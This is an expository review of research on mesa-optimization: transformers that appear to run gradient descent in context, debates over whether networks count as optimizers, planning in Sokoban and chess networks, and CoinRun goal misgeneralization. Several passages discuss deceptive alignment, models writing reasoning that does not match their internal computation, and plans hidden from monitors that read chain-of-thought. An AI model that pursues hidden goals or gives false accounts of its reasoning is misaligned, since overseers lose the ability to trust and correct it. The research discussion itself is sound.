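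Wu and colleagues found a related result in small networks trained to multiply. They padded the numbers with extra zeros, which carry no information but give the network more positions to compute in. Ordinary networks became more accurate with the padding, reaching 99% on pairs of five-digit numbers. The accuracy of myopic networks, which have no incentive to use a position for anything except predicting its own next token, fell from 39% to 5%. Networks can therefore use the extra positions for computation, provided that training gives them an incentive to prepare for later tokens.

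Newer studies of reasoning without written steps have tested whether models can calculate, but not whether they compare options. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model must subtract before it can choose between "is" and "are". Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out the answer, but not in time to get the verb right, and wrote things like "there are 1 dog". The 14-billion-weight model managed both. In a small experiment with Gemma-3-27B, Maar and colleagues also found signs that a planned answer affected the verb several tokens earlier. The amount of calculation that models can do without writing it out seems to grow with size, but one subtraction is much simpler than searching a tree of possibilities.

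A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its activations, but the model does not always make its choice there. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who biased models toward a wrong answer and found that they often wrote reasoning to justify it. The answer must have influenced the reasoning before the model wrote the answer down. Maar and colleagues add that the finding extends to newer reasoning models. A model that lists options in its written reasoning has therefore not necessarily searched through them. This also matters for safety, because human or automated monitors that read the reasoning would miss a plan that exists only in the activations.

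Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training methods may explain why planning inside the activations is still weak. A model learning from existing text always sees the correct previous words. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it is penalized for that one error and then continues from "an", as though it had planned correctly. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own answers has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. However, neither Hanna and Ameisen nor the other researchers have compared the two kinds of training on these tests.

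## Arguments over whether these networks count as optimizers

The most explicit argument over the 2019 definition was about one of the simplest networks, a layer of linear attention that takes a gradient step on a regression problem. Participants agreed on what the layer computes but disagreed about whether that makes it an optimizer.

### The exchange over the regression transformer

The paper by von Oswald and colleagues first appeared in December 2022, and Lawrence Chan's *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) summarized it on a forum for AI safety researchers. David Dalrymple, commenting as Davidad, called it "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Hubinger and colleagues had thanked Dalrymple for feedback on their paper, so he presumably knew how they used the term.

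One commenter objected that the usual worries about optimizers depend on what they optimize. A loss on pairs of numbers has nothing to do with consequences in the world, so the arguments about power-seeking do not apply. The reply was that the 2019 definition does not mention consequences, and that if only power-seeking agents counted, the gradient descent that trains neural networks would not be an optimizer either. Both points seem right. The regression result provides little evidence about dangerous goals, but that is no reason to avoid calling the networks optimizers.

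Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, had a more serious objection. The definition requires the system to represent an objective function explicitly, and nostalgebraist found none in the layer. Unlike a program that can compute the derivative of any function, the attention layer contains only a fixed formula that happens to be the derivative of a loss, so nobody could "retarget" it to another loss.

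The earlier regression example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a learning rate of 0.1, shows the problem. The layer's first step gives a weight of 1.0 and a prediction of 3. Suppose someone wanted it to minimize the absolute error, |w − 2| + |2w − 4|, instead of the squared error. The slope of this loss at w = 0 is −3, so the first step would give a weight of 0.3 and a prediction of 0.9. For the layer to take that step, both examples would have to contribute the value 1, the sign of their errors, instead of 2 and 4. But each value is a linear combination of the example's input and label, and the second pair is twice the first, so its value is always twice as large. Lowering the learning rate to 0.03 gives 0.9 on this prompt. But if the labels double to 4 and 8, the step on the absolute error would still give 0.9, while the layer outputs 1.8.

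According to Chan's post, nostalgebraist thought it "vacuous" to call such a layer an optimizer, because if an optimizer doesn't need some ability to adapt to a new objective, any program optimizes a function that is highest when the program does whatever it does. Hubinger and colleagues had used the same construction to describe the behavioral objective of a bottle cap, but they excluded it as a mesa-objective by requiring that a mesa-objective be "explicitly represented".

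Nostalgebraist did accept a narrower claim, that the layer implements gradient-descent-on-squared-error as a single unit. This claim is substantive because the trained layer failed on large inputs just as gradient descent does, and it kept improving when von Oswald and colleagues applied it repeatedly. An arbitrary program labeled as gradient descent would not pass those tests. Nostalgebraist also pointed out that if a real language model works out from the prompt what to optimize, a layer with one fixed loss can't be the mechanism. This is a real concern for pretrained models, because there is evidence that examples often serve to identify a task.

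One reply to nostalgebraist, which the thread did not develop, is that the layer's loss depends on the examples, so a new prompt does change what the layer minimizes. If the labels are 3 and 6, repeated steps move toward a weight of 3 instead of 2. The way the layer scores errors stays fixed. One could call that a fixed objective or an objective template that each prompt fills in, and the 2019 wording leaves both readings open.

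Chan agreed that it makes sense to define an optimizer as a retargetable search process, and added the criticism to his post, but he was still confused about the details. He asked whether a circuit would qualify if it could switch between squared, absolute and maximum error depending on the prompt. He also asked whether it would qualify if no prompt could make it switch but changing one parameter inside the network could, and how much of a circuit one could change before it became a new circuit. He guessed that there might be no clear cutoff, as with "agent" and "deceptive alignment".

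The regression example suggests that the answer depends on which objectives one wants to allow. Switching from squared to absolute error only requires replacing each example's error with its sign, which a position-wise network before the attention layer could do. Maximum error counts only the worst-fitted example, here the second one, so a step gives a weight of 0.2 and a prediction of 0.6. To find that example, the network has to compare all of them, which takes more machinery. Someone who made the first change would probably say they had retargeted the circuit, but the second would require rebuilding a good part of it.

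Both sides can cite the 2019 paper. Hubinger and colleagues call learning algorithms optimizers because they search a space of parameters and improve them with respect to an objective, which fits Dalrymple's reading. They also cite Universal Planning Networks, which plan by running gradient descent, as a learned system that performs optimization, though the optimization is built in. But those networks use automatic differentiation, which computes the derivative of whatever function it is given, and nostalgebraist could not find that general ability in the attention layer.

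Chan's smaller complaint was that von Oswald and colleagues claimed to understand the inner workings of transformers that learn in context but had explained the mechanism only for single layers of attention. The paper's first author replied in the thread that the claim was fair only for transformers made of self-attention, on the simple problems studied.

Informed readers disagreed about whether this network counts as an optimizer, even though it has one layer and a known algorithm. Their disagreement suggests that full access to a network's weights is not enough to settle the question.

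### Checking the networks against the definition

The 2019 definition requires a search space, a search through it for high-scoring answers, and an explicitly represented objective. A network can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, where the task itself is optimization. This adds a further condition, that a mesa-optimizer optimizes because doing so is useful for solving some given task. The table applies these conditions to the networks described so far.

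| Networks | Search space | Compares candidates? | Explicit objective? | Task other than learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent agents trained to adapt to new tasks | Actions or predictions | Not shown | Not shown | No |
| Small transformers trained on regression | Linear models | No, they improve one estimate | Squared error, fixed in the weights | No |
| Small transformers trained on simulated sequences | Linear models | No, they improve one estimate | Squared error, fixed in the weights | Partly |
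| Language models learning from a prompt | Unclear | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |
| Language models writing rhymes | Words | Two are active, but no comparison found | Not shown | Yes |
| Sokoban network (DRC) | Routes | Yes | Spread over many weights | Yes |
| Leela Chess Zero without tree search | Lines of play | Represents two, but comparison unclear | Not tested | Partly |

No network in the table meets every condition on a strict reading. The regression transformers have the clearest objective but only one candidate. The Sokoban network has competing candidates, but its objective is hard to locate. It still comes closest, because it was never trained to learn or to imitate a search.

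The column on candidates sets a stricter test than it appears to. Gradient descent also improves a single estimate, using the slope of the loss at that point, without listing alternatives. If an optimizer has to compare candidates, then neither gradient descent nor the base optimizer in the 2019 paper is one. Gradient descent qualifies only if successive improvement counts as search. In that case, the regression transformers meet the first three conditions, provided that a loss fixed in the weights counts as represented.

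They would still fail the condition about the task, since von Oswald and colleagues trained them on regression problems, where fitting each new problem was the whole job. It is unclear how seriously to take this condition, because Hubinger and colleagues' own nearest example, *RL²*, was explicit meta-learning. Chan put the regression paper in the same category as *RL²* and found the mechanism more interesting than the label. Dropping the condition would mean that mesa-optimizers have existed since at least 2016. If it is kept, the regression studies show that training can build an optimizer when the task calls for one, which is less surprising than training building one when the task doesn't.

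The simulated sequences fall in between, because predicting the next element required learning each sequence's own rule. Leela's network is also a partial case, because training rewarded it for matching the results of tree searches.

### Too loose to exclude anything

Critics of the definition object to it in opposite ways. Nostalgebraist objects that a loose reading counts everything as an optimizer. For example, hardly anyone wants to worry about the goals of a program that averages numbers, but a loose reading would make it an optimizer. Given 2 and 4, it returns 3, which is the number m that minimizes (m − 2)² + (m − 4)², so it would have a different objective for every list. A program that returns the median would also count, because the median minimizes the sum of absolute distances.

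Definitions based on behavior have the same problem. *Searching for Search* (2022), by NicholasKees and janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, discusses a popular one by Alex Flint. He defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances. This works well for an agent acting on its surroundings. Applied to a network's internal computation, it also counts image classifiers as optimizers, because they narrow a huge variety of noisy pictures layer by layer to a single label. The 2019 paper used image classifiers as its example of systems that are not mesa-optimizers.

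A common fix to the definition of search is to require generality, so that a search process must take in a problem from a broad class and return a solution that scores well. This excludes averages and most lookup tables, because each handles only one sort of problem. But it includes procedures that many people would not call search, such as Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves any system of linear equations directly, without trying wrong answers.

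The mesa-layer shows why it is awkward to define search as requiring intermediate guesses. The original version updated an inverse matrix without such guesses, whereas MesaNet's faster version starts from a guess and improves it. Both solve essentially the same problem with the same learned keys and values. Under this definition, engineers turned a layer that did not search into one that did by making it faster, although its objective, which is what matters for alignment, hardly changed.

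### Too strict for real networks

The opposite complaint is that the definition fits textbook programs but could miss trained networks that do something equally worrying. NicholasKees and janus point out that people rarely solve problems by listing complete solutions and scoring them. Strong chess players see familiar groups of pieces as single units, so they have less to consider, though this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. People also reason about constraints. Any plan for a long trip is likely to involve booking a flight and getting to the airport, and a chess player may look for threats that every good plan has to deal with. A network that worked this way would contain representations of threats or bottlenecks, and a researcher looking for complete candidate plans would find none.

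The Sokoban network partly supports this. Its routes compete while the network is still building them. Taufeeque and colleagues at first found no stored value for each plan and doubted that the network searched.

NicholasKees and janus warn about this sort of negative result, because a researcher who sets out to test whether a network proposes candidates may end up testing whether it proposes them in a form that a linear probe can detect. Positive results can also mislead. A probe that seems to detect "king safety" in a chess network may be detecting the number of pieces left on the board, since the two are correlated.

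They also doubted that transformers would search much, partly because the layers do not share weights, so a network would have to learn the same evaluation separately for each stage. The best evidence of competing plans comes from DRC, which does reuse its weights. That fits the argument, though DRC also differs from Leela in its task, training and board-shaped memory.

Loosening the definition in this direction makes it hard to say what would count against it. NicholasKees and janus concede that they do not really understand the question when they ask whether a system is searching. The best reply is probably that researchers can make progress without answering that question. For example, the account of how the Sokoban network builds its routes holds whatever the process is called.

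### Changing what a search is looking for

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had proposed a practical use for retargetability some months before the exchange over the regression transformer. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022), he assumes that an advanced AI has internal concepts that match human ones and a general search process that takes its target as an input. Researchers with good enough tools would find the search process and the concept they want it to target, such as what the user intends, and connect the two. This would remove the inner alignment problem, because nobody would have to rely on training to produce the right mesa-objective. Choosing a good target would be as hard as before, and Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence.

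Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he expected the assumption about search to be false in the systems that matter. He gave it a low prior probability because he saw it as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and he found the arguments for it too weak to move him much. He also thought search was inefficient. A model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten, or even a million, but then most of the work is deciding which plans to consider.

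His numbers convert easily to bits, the unit the 2019 paper uses, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Picking one plan out of 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits. Comparing ten plans supplies about 3 bits and comparing a million supplies about 20, so at least 310 come from whatever proposed the plans. A researcher who changed only the final comparison would leave nearly all of the system's optimization aimed at the old target.

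Wentworth answered that Shah was treating search as brute force. A* search, by contrast, explores paths in order of the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. A program can produce such estimates automatically by ignoring some of the problem's constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which works for any start and any goal. General-purpose search could therefore be efficient and still accept a new goal. This is the strongest reply to the low prior, because it removes the supposed choice between slow general search and fast special-purpose rules.

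Shah then described two systems that Wentworth might have in mind. The first uses A* as a subroutine, which the rest of the system calls on whatever subproblem it has just formulated. The second consists entirely of A*, with a single goal built in. Wentworth meant roughly the first. This surprised Shah because, on his understanding, such a system is not a mesa-optimizer, since he could not see what its mesa-objective would be. He also saw no reason for the second system to be retargetable, because training would fill it with shortcuts specific to its goal.

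If Shah is right, retargetability and mesa-optimization don't always occur together, because the system easiest to retarget has no settled objective of its own and the one with a settled objective is hard to retarget. Making retargetability part of the definition, as nostalgebraist proposed and Chan was inclined to accept, would then exclude some of the systems that most worried the 2019 paper's writers. Wentworth responded that a general search would call itself on subproblems, so researchers would only need to change the target of the outermost call. Shah found that plausible and saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail in such a system, though he still expected real systems to depend more on knowledge of their training domains.

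Another commenter made the same point with Stockfish, a chess engine that is clearly a search program. If someone wanted it to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has, the tree search would still run, but the rules that make it fast are designed to estimate the chance of winning, and its endgame tables would be useless. Stockfish can be given a new target, but it becomes a much worse program. Retargetability therefore comes in degrees, and strong pressure for performance tends to lower it. Others replied that an AI general enough to be dangerous has to handle many goals anyway, and that a retargeted system may not need to be as good as its rivals unless competition is fierce.

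The rhyme and Sokoban interventions tested little of this, because they changed candidates and left the way of choosing alone.

### Direct and amortized optimization

A different repair gives up the yes-or-no question. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) borrows a distinction from Bayesian statistics. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each new situation when it meets it, as tree search does. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from situations to solutions in advance and then just applies it. In symbols, direct optimization finds the best answer θ for the input x at hand:

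θ* = argmin over θ of loss(θ, x)

Amortized optimization finds one set of weights φ that does well across a collection of inputs with known solutions, then computes the answer to each new input x as f(x; φ).

Direct and amortized optimizers should fail differently. A direct optimizer with enough computing time can find solutions unlike anything it has done before, so a chess program with tree search needs only the rules. An amortized player needs to train on millions of games, and its behavior in strange positions depends on how well its learned mapping generalizes. Millidge expected amortized systems to be safer for this reason, although he was unsure about much of the argument.

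On Millidge's account, mesa-optimization happens when amortized training produces a direct optimizer inside the learned mapping, because solving the problem from scratch turns out to be the best way to get the right answer. One commenter objected that a direct optimizer sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer, and the two definitions are close. But Millidge also describes amortized optimization and mixtures of the two kinds of optimization. AlphaZero, for example, uses amortized estimates of good moves to guide a direct search. The single attention layer is also a mixture. It computes the errors on the current examples from scratch, but its step size is an amortized estimate that suits the average prompt, so it overshoots on unusual ones.

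Millidge doubted that powerful direct optimizers would form inside current networks, because a forward pass has a fixed length, no recurrence and no support for branching. The strongest reply is that nobody knows what a direct optimizer needs. The space of feed-forward networks is very large, and Leela represents alternative lines of play without recurrence. Millidge himself noted that a network might do better across several forward passes by writing text, possibly containing hidden information, for later passes to read. That possibility has become more important now that language models write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

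### Whether training favors inner search

One argument against mesa-optimization accepts the definition but denies that training will produce mesa-optimizers. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) argued that training would favor search partly because a search procedure can be a short description of complicated behavior. But short programs can be slow to run. Perhaps the shortest sorting program shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, which takes an average of 3.6 million shuffles for ten items, while an ordinary method needs at most 45 comparisons. Human programmers like short programs because they save the programmers' time. Gradient descent starts from a network whose size and number of steps are already fixed, and looks for the weights that do best within those limits. Any computation used for search is then unavailable for better rules of thumb.

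Hubinger and colleagues had conceded much of this. They wrote that when developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, most of the optimization should generally happen during training and leave a network of well-tuned heuristics.

The best reply is that search and heuristics are not exclusive, and that a little search can be worth the extra computation. The Sokoban agents gave up reward to walk in circles while their plans improved, so the extra computation was evidently useful to them. The regression results also weaken the related argument that gradient descent is very unlikely to produce an optimization algorithm. One forum writer who had argued that training would have great difficulty finding such algorithms withdrew the argument after learning of these results. The same writer added that the results do not show that a trained transformer produces most of its outputs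 by running such an algorithm, and that predicting numbers by gradient descent seems much less dangerous than planning in the world.

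## How researchers have used, changed or dropped the term

In December 2022, David Dalrymple wrote that the regression transformer showed mesa-optimizers to be real. Von Oswald and colleagues, who had trained the model, were describing it in other words at the time, and added the term to their abstract only in the version they published the next year. They also used the term in the abstract of their follow-up paper, but later removed it. These changes are some evidence about whether the 2019 concept guided the research or named work already under way.

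### Five abstracts

| Version | Main claim in the abstract | Uses "mesa"? |
|---|---|---|
| Regression paper, December 2022 | Trained transformers implement gradient descent in their forward pass | No |
| Regression paper, 2023 conference version | Trained transformers become mesa-optimizers | Yes |
| Regression paper, listing on Google's research site | Training finds the hand-built weights, or a very similar model | No |
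| *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023 | Transformers may perform well because their architecture favors mesa-optimization | Yes |
| The same paper, 2024 revision | Next-token training on synthetic sequences produces a "subsidiary learning algorithm" | No |

Von Oswald and colleagues relabeled the result in their regression paper with little change to the claim. The 2023 abstract calls trained transformers mesa-optimizers, meaning that they fit models by gradient descent as they run, which is close to what the earlier abstract claimed. Both versions limit the understanding gained to regression problems. In the introduction, the researchers credit Hubinger and colleagues with the name for an optimizer that emerges inside a trained network, and describe their own result as one possible realization of the idea. Their summary of the idea leaves out two other requirements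 of the 2019 definition, a search and an explicitly represented objective.

The team may have taken the word from the forum thread, where the paper's first author mentioned that he was working on a second version. But they may well have known the 2019 paper already, and the thread doesn't show where they got the word. In the Google listing, von Oswald and colleagues more cautiously claim to understand in-context learning "at least on our simple regression tasks". The listing is undated, so this wording could come from an earlier draft or a later one.

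Some readers took the abstract to promise more than this. The forum essay *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* quotes the December 2022 wording, and its author admits to having expected an explanation of how GPT learns from a few examples. Someone skimming the abstract could easily expect that, since GPT is also a trained transformer that learns in context, but the experiments were about fitting lines.

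In the abstract of their 2023 follow-up paper, von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized much more broadly that transformers perform well because of a bias toward mesa-optimization. They described this as a learned process in which the network first constructs an internal objective and then finds a solution to it by optimization. This is closer to the 2019 definition than the regression paper's wording, because the objective is a separate part of the process. But their analysis of networks trained on simple sequences could not show why transformers do well on language.

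The 2024 abstract begins with "some autoregressive models" and states that the experiments used synthetic tasks. It replaces "mesa" with "subsidiary", which is close to a translation, so the idea remains. The title still uses "mesa". The claims were only partly narrowed, because the abstract still ends by saying that the findings explain in-context learning as a product of training on next-token prediction, without mentioning synthetic data there.

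Other theorists adopted a broader version of the hypothesis. By late 2024, mesa-optimization had become a popular hypothesis for explaining in-context learning, according to the conference slides *Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressive Transformers* (Zheng, 2024). Zheng states the hypothesis as "Transformers learn some algorithms" during training, which would include a network that learned to copy or to sort. In the accompanying paper, Zheng and colleagues conclude that their proof "validates the rationality of the mesa-optimization hypothesis", but they proved only that one linear layer learns to take one gradient step if the data meet certain conditions.

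One participant in the 2022 thread accepted the label for the regression transformers but noted that they do not choose actions for their consequences. The participant predicted that someone would find mesa-optimizers that do this in Decision Transformers, which are trained to choose actions. The best evidence for them since then has come from the Sokoban network, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer.

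### What would have happened without the concept

Most of the regression paper does not depend on its reference to Hubinger and colleagues. Its data follow a 2022 setup by Garg and colleagues, and its construction builds on Schlag and colleagues' link between linear attention and fast weights. Von Oswald and colleagues trace the idea of networks that learn a learning algorithm back to work from 1987 onward. Their main hypothesis, which they state without the word "mesa", is that in-context learning happens by gradient-based optimization of an inner loss that the network constructs from the prompt.

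Akyürek and colleagues worked on the same hypothesis at the same time as von Oswald and colleagues, who acknowledge the parallel effort. Akyürek and colleagues arrived at it without the concept of mesa-optimization, proposing in their abstract that transformers encode smaller models in their activations and update these models as new examples appear.

Zheng and colleagues asked whether next-token training produces a mesa-optimizer. A year earlier, Ahn and colleagues had asked whether transformers can learn to implement algorithms like gradient descent by training on random problems. The two groups studied different kinds of training but were looking for almost the same thing, so Zheng and colleagues deserve less credit for the question.

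The research has also continued without the term. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) study which learning algorithms transformers use in context, and describe their answer as kernel gradient descent. They trained one-layer transformers to classify points on a sphere, a task with discrete answers like those of a language model, and compared them with gradient descent using von Oswald and colleagues' measures. Linear attention again took an ordinary gradient step. Softmax attention took a step in which nearby examples counted much more than distant ones, and its step size depended on the prompt.

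The varying step size removes a weakness of the earlier constructions, which used the same learning rate for every prompt. In the formula that Dragutinović and colleagues derive, the step size is inversely proportional to the total similarity between the query and the examples. With a kernel of width 1, the step is about 2.7 times as large when every example is at right angles to the query as when every example coincides with it. This is an advance on the 2022 work, but the 2019 concept of mesa-optimization played no visible part in it.

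The search for planning in game-playing networks is better evidence of the concept's influence, although it also began before the 2019 paper. Guez and colleagues published the Sokoban network some months earlier, and they wanted to know whether planning could emerge without a built-in planner. They did not look for an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues did, and gave mesa-optimization as a reason. Their experiment with unfinished routes of different lengths separates the network's internal criterion from its training reward, and it is hard to see why anyone would run it without that distinction in mind.

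| Work | What it took from the 2019 paper | What it took from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues, regression | A name for the result | Fast weights, Garg and colleagues' task |
| Zheng and colleagues | The wording of the question | The construction they proved training finds |
| Deutch and colleagues | A name for the explanation their untrained network ruled out | The comparison they were criticizing |
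| Taufeeque and colleagues | A reason to look for an internal objective | Guez and colleagues' network |

### The experiments Hubinger proposed

In the months after the 2019 paper, Hubinger tried to turn the theory into experiments. His 2019 forum post *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, which he called mostly a brain dump, contains five proposals and a longer list of questions. The post is the most direct evidence of what the concept made a researcher want to test.

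| Proposal | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Reward side-channels | Show an agent its latest reward during training, then show it a false one in the test |
| Cross-episodic objectives | Give an agent a way to raise its reward in the next episode, and see whether it uses it |
| Objective unidentifiability | Train an agent where several simple goals would earn the same reward, then test it where they differ |
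| Zero-shot objectives | Have a language model act in an environment, and infer what goal would explain its actions |
| Robust reward learning | Train an agent that predicts rewards, and see whether training on its worst errors corrects its objective |

The side-channel experiment was meant to test whether a goal is stored in the network's weights or read from the surroundings. For example, an agent might be rewarded for reaching a lamp and also be able to see its latest reward on a display. In the test, the number on the display rises when the agent approaches a table. The agent should keep going to the lamp if training has fixed the lamp as its goal, but go to the table if it has learned to pursue whatever raises the number. Hubinger cared about the difference because an agent that takes its goal from a model of the world might be easier to correct, or might be deceiving its trainers.

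A commenter questioned whether the cross-episode experiment would be informative about inner alignment. If training scrambles the network's weights whenever an episode goes badly, agents that prepare for the next episode will survive longer, so training selects for that behavior. Hubinger agreed that one could instead see this as a problem with the choice of objective, but thought it was a safety concern either way.

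Hubinger's language-model proposal was to see whether GPT-2 could play chess, or a new game explained in its prompt. He thought success would seem to imply that the model had learned some sort of optimization algorithm. This inference now looks too quick. Demircan and colleagues later found that Llama could learn a small game from rewards in its prompt, and that signals inside the model resembled the error signal of a learner that does no search. A model could also play well using stored rules of thumb, so researchers had to examine the internals of the chess program Leela's network to find out whether it looked ahead.

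Hubinger's longer list of questions anticipated some of the best later experiments. He asked whether one could design a network that would learn tree search by itself, and how memory, variety in the environment and built-in search would affect this. Work on Sokoban bears on the memory question. He also asked whether a network that has to model a search algorithm would learn to search. Leela's network partly answers this, since it was trained to imitate the results of tree searches and learned to look some moves ahead. But Jenner and colleagues studied an existing chess engine, whose network was not built because of the 2019 proposal.

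In an early response written for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, one commentator agreed that experiments would help researchers understand mesa-optimization, citing Hubinger's post as one reason. But the commentator doubted that the techniques of the time could produce the powerful learned search that would make the worst failures possible. Classifying simpler failures seemed more promising, and researchers went on to do roughly that.

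### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

Researchers followed the objective unidentifiability proposal more closely than any other. In September 2019, Hubinger expanded it into the experiment he most wanted someone to do, showing that a network's abilities can carry over to a new situation while its objective does not. He defined an inner alignment failure in the same way. He believed the network would need to search internally, because otherwise it would have no objective that could fail to carry over.

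Rohin Shah, who had drafted a similar proposal, disagreed about the role of search. He argued that a network can learn rules of thumb that work well in new situations and look nothing like search, and that an observer can still infer from its behavior what goal it seems to have. Shah was also less interested in which wrong goal a network learns, because he thought there were so many possibilities that some wrong goal was basically inevitable.

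Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and three collaborators ran the experiments in 2021 as part of AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research program, using video-game environments from a standard benchmark called Procgen. In one of these, CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the far right, past enemies and obstacles. After training agents on these levels, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agents could still reach. The agents generally ignored the coin, though they sometimes hit it by accident, and ran to the end of the level, dodging enemies as skillfully as before.

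The researchers then varied how often the coin was placed at random during training. Agents were less likely to run past the coin when it was placed at random more often. A reader of their chart noticed that moving it in only 2% of training levels cut this failure to about a third, but that other failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, became more common. A little variety may have taught the agents that running right was not the whole task, without teaching them to do the harder task well.

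They also tested three other environments:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner even after the cheese moved. Hubinger had suggested this test.
- An agent trained to find a yellow gem had to choose between a red gem and a yellow star, and almost always went to the star.
- An agent that needed keys to open chests trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

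The gem experiment closely resembles the red-door example in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, in which an agent might learn to seek redness or doors. An agent with the wrong goal there would be a mesa-optimizer. The agent that preferred yellow may have been one too, but the experiment could not show whether it was. Running to the right requires no search guided by an objective, so CoinRun supports Shah's view that a network can fail in this way without being a mesa-optimizer. CoinRun also produced a clean result with ordinary agents, although Shah and Hubinger had partly shared an expectation that researchers might have to build a solver into the network to get one.

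Koch, Langosco and their collaborators looked inside the CoinRun agent for signs of what it valued. The network had two outputs, one that chose the next action and one that estimated future reward. An earlier interpretability study of a similar agent had suggested that the estimate rose when a coin was in view. The team found that in levels with a moved coin, the network generally no longer assigned the coin positive value. In one playthrough that they tracked from start to finish, the estimate rose much more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than when the coin came into view. The model from the earlier study also ran past moved coins.

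This is a good warning about interpretability, because a feature that seems to represent a goal on the training levels may represent something that only correlates with it. It is not a discovery of a mesa-objective. The agent does not use the estimate to choose actions, so the estimate cannot be its criterion for choosing them.

Koch, Langosco and their collaborators called the failure a lack of "objective robustness", and later work named it goal misgeneralization. They took the idea of a behavioral objective from the 2019 paper but used it informally, to mean whatever goal an observer would naturally attribute to the agent. They left a formal definition for later, saying it was outside the scope of their project. A later paper on goal misgeneralization cites Hubinger and colleagues for the point that when a task has many stand-ins for its real goal, it may be very hard to predict which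 one a system will adopt.

In 2022, Shah and several co-authors defined goal misgeneralization as learning a function that has robust capabilities but pursues an undesired goal. Since it is difficult to say what a neural network's capabilities are, they provisionally counted a model as capable of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning from scratch. A CoinRun agent that needs only brief extra training to fetch coins from anywhere would be capable of fetching them. "A little" is vague, but an experimenter can measure how much training the agent needs without deciding whether the network contains a search.

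The main advantage of the behavioral definition is that observers can agree on what an agent does. Anyone watching the CoinRun agent can see that it runs past the coin, whereas two groups studying the Sokoban network in detail disagreed about whether it searched. The disadvantage is that behavior often fits several goals. Koch, Langosco and their collaborators described the key-collecting agent as wanting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. One reader wondered whether it had learned to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. An observer could test the two descriptions in levels where they predict different behavior, but every new test will leave other descriptions possible. Finding the agent's internal criterion, if it had one, would end this testing sooner.

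In a paper that first appeared in 2022, Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann warn that AI systems may learn misaligned, internally represented goals that carry over beyond their training conditions. Unlike a purely behavioral definition, this description requires the goal to be represented inside the network, but it does not require the network to find its actions by search. The Sokoban network might fit this description more easily than the 2019 one, because its preference for some routes is visible in its activations even though no single part of it contains an explicit objective.

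The shift to goal misgeneralization looks less like a rejection given what Hubinger himself emphasized. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, he said that one of the main distinctions the 2019 paper tries to draw is between the loss function used in training and the objective a model learns to follow. Goal misgeneralization keeps that distinction but drops the requirement that the model be an optimizer. Hubinger made the same point in the comments on his 2019 list of experiments. A commenter noted that people use "RL agent" both for an agent trained by reinforcement learning and for one that tries to maximize its reward. Hubinger replied that he only ever meant the first, since training an agent on reward does not guarantee that the agent is trying to get it.

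### The term in 2026

The term "mesa-optimizer" is not prominent in interpretability research, although interpretability researchers would be the ones to find one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for studying the insides of neural networks and asks whether they make AI safer. It has three separate case studies of induction heads but no section on mesa-optimization. It opens with deceptive alignment as an example of a failure that ordinary safety training does not reliably prevent, but cites a 2024 paper by Hubinger and others, not the 2019 one. The survey also describes recent calls for interpretability to make reproducible, falsifiable claims. The claim that a network contains a mesa-optimizer has been difficult to put in that form.

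The term is more common in writing that introduces AI safety to other audiences. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, keeps fairly close to the original meaning, including the argument that varied inputs favor search. Its example of a mismatched objective is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more offspring, but people pursue pleasure, love and curiosity, and many use contraception. The text adds that mesa-optimization can arise in models trained to predict the next word. That is possible, but no experiment on a pretrained language model has yet found all the parts that the 2019 definition requires.

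*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, defines mesa-optimization as a model pursuing objectives that diverge from its training goals, which makes every mesa-optimizer misaligned by definition. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper kept mesa-optimization separate from misalignment, because a model could search internally for exactly what its trainers wanted. *Institutional AI* also states that several pressures, including compression and task complexity, make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems. The 2019 paper proposed those pressures as hypotheses and described others that work against mesa-optimization. *Institutional AI* leaves out these opposing pressures.

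*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) uses the mesa-objective to introduce deceptive alignment, and claims that interpretability research has since shown the worry to be, "if anything, understated". Part of its evidence is a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues, in which the model sometimes wrote plausible reasoning that did not match the computation researchers traced inside it. This mismatch is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning. But it occurred on ordinary questions where the model had no reason to deceive anyone, as *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* points out. The finding is not evidence of a mesa-objective, because a model can give a false account of how it did a sum without having any objective of its own.
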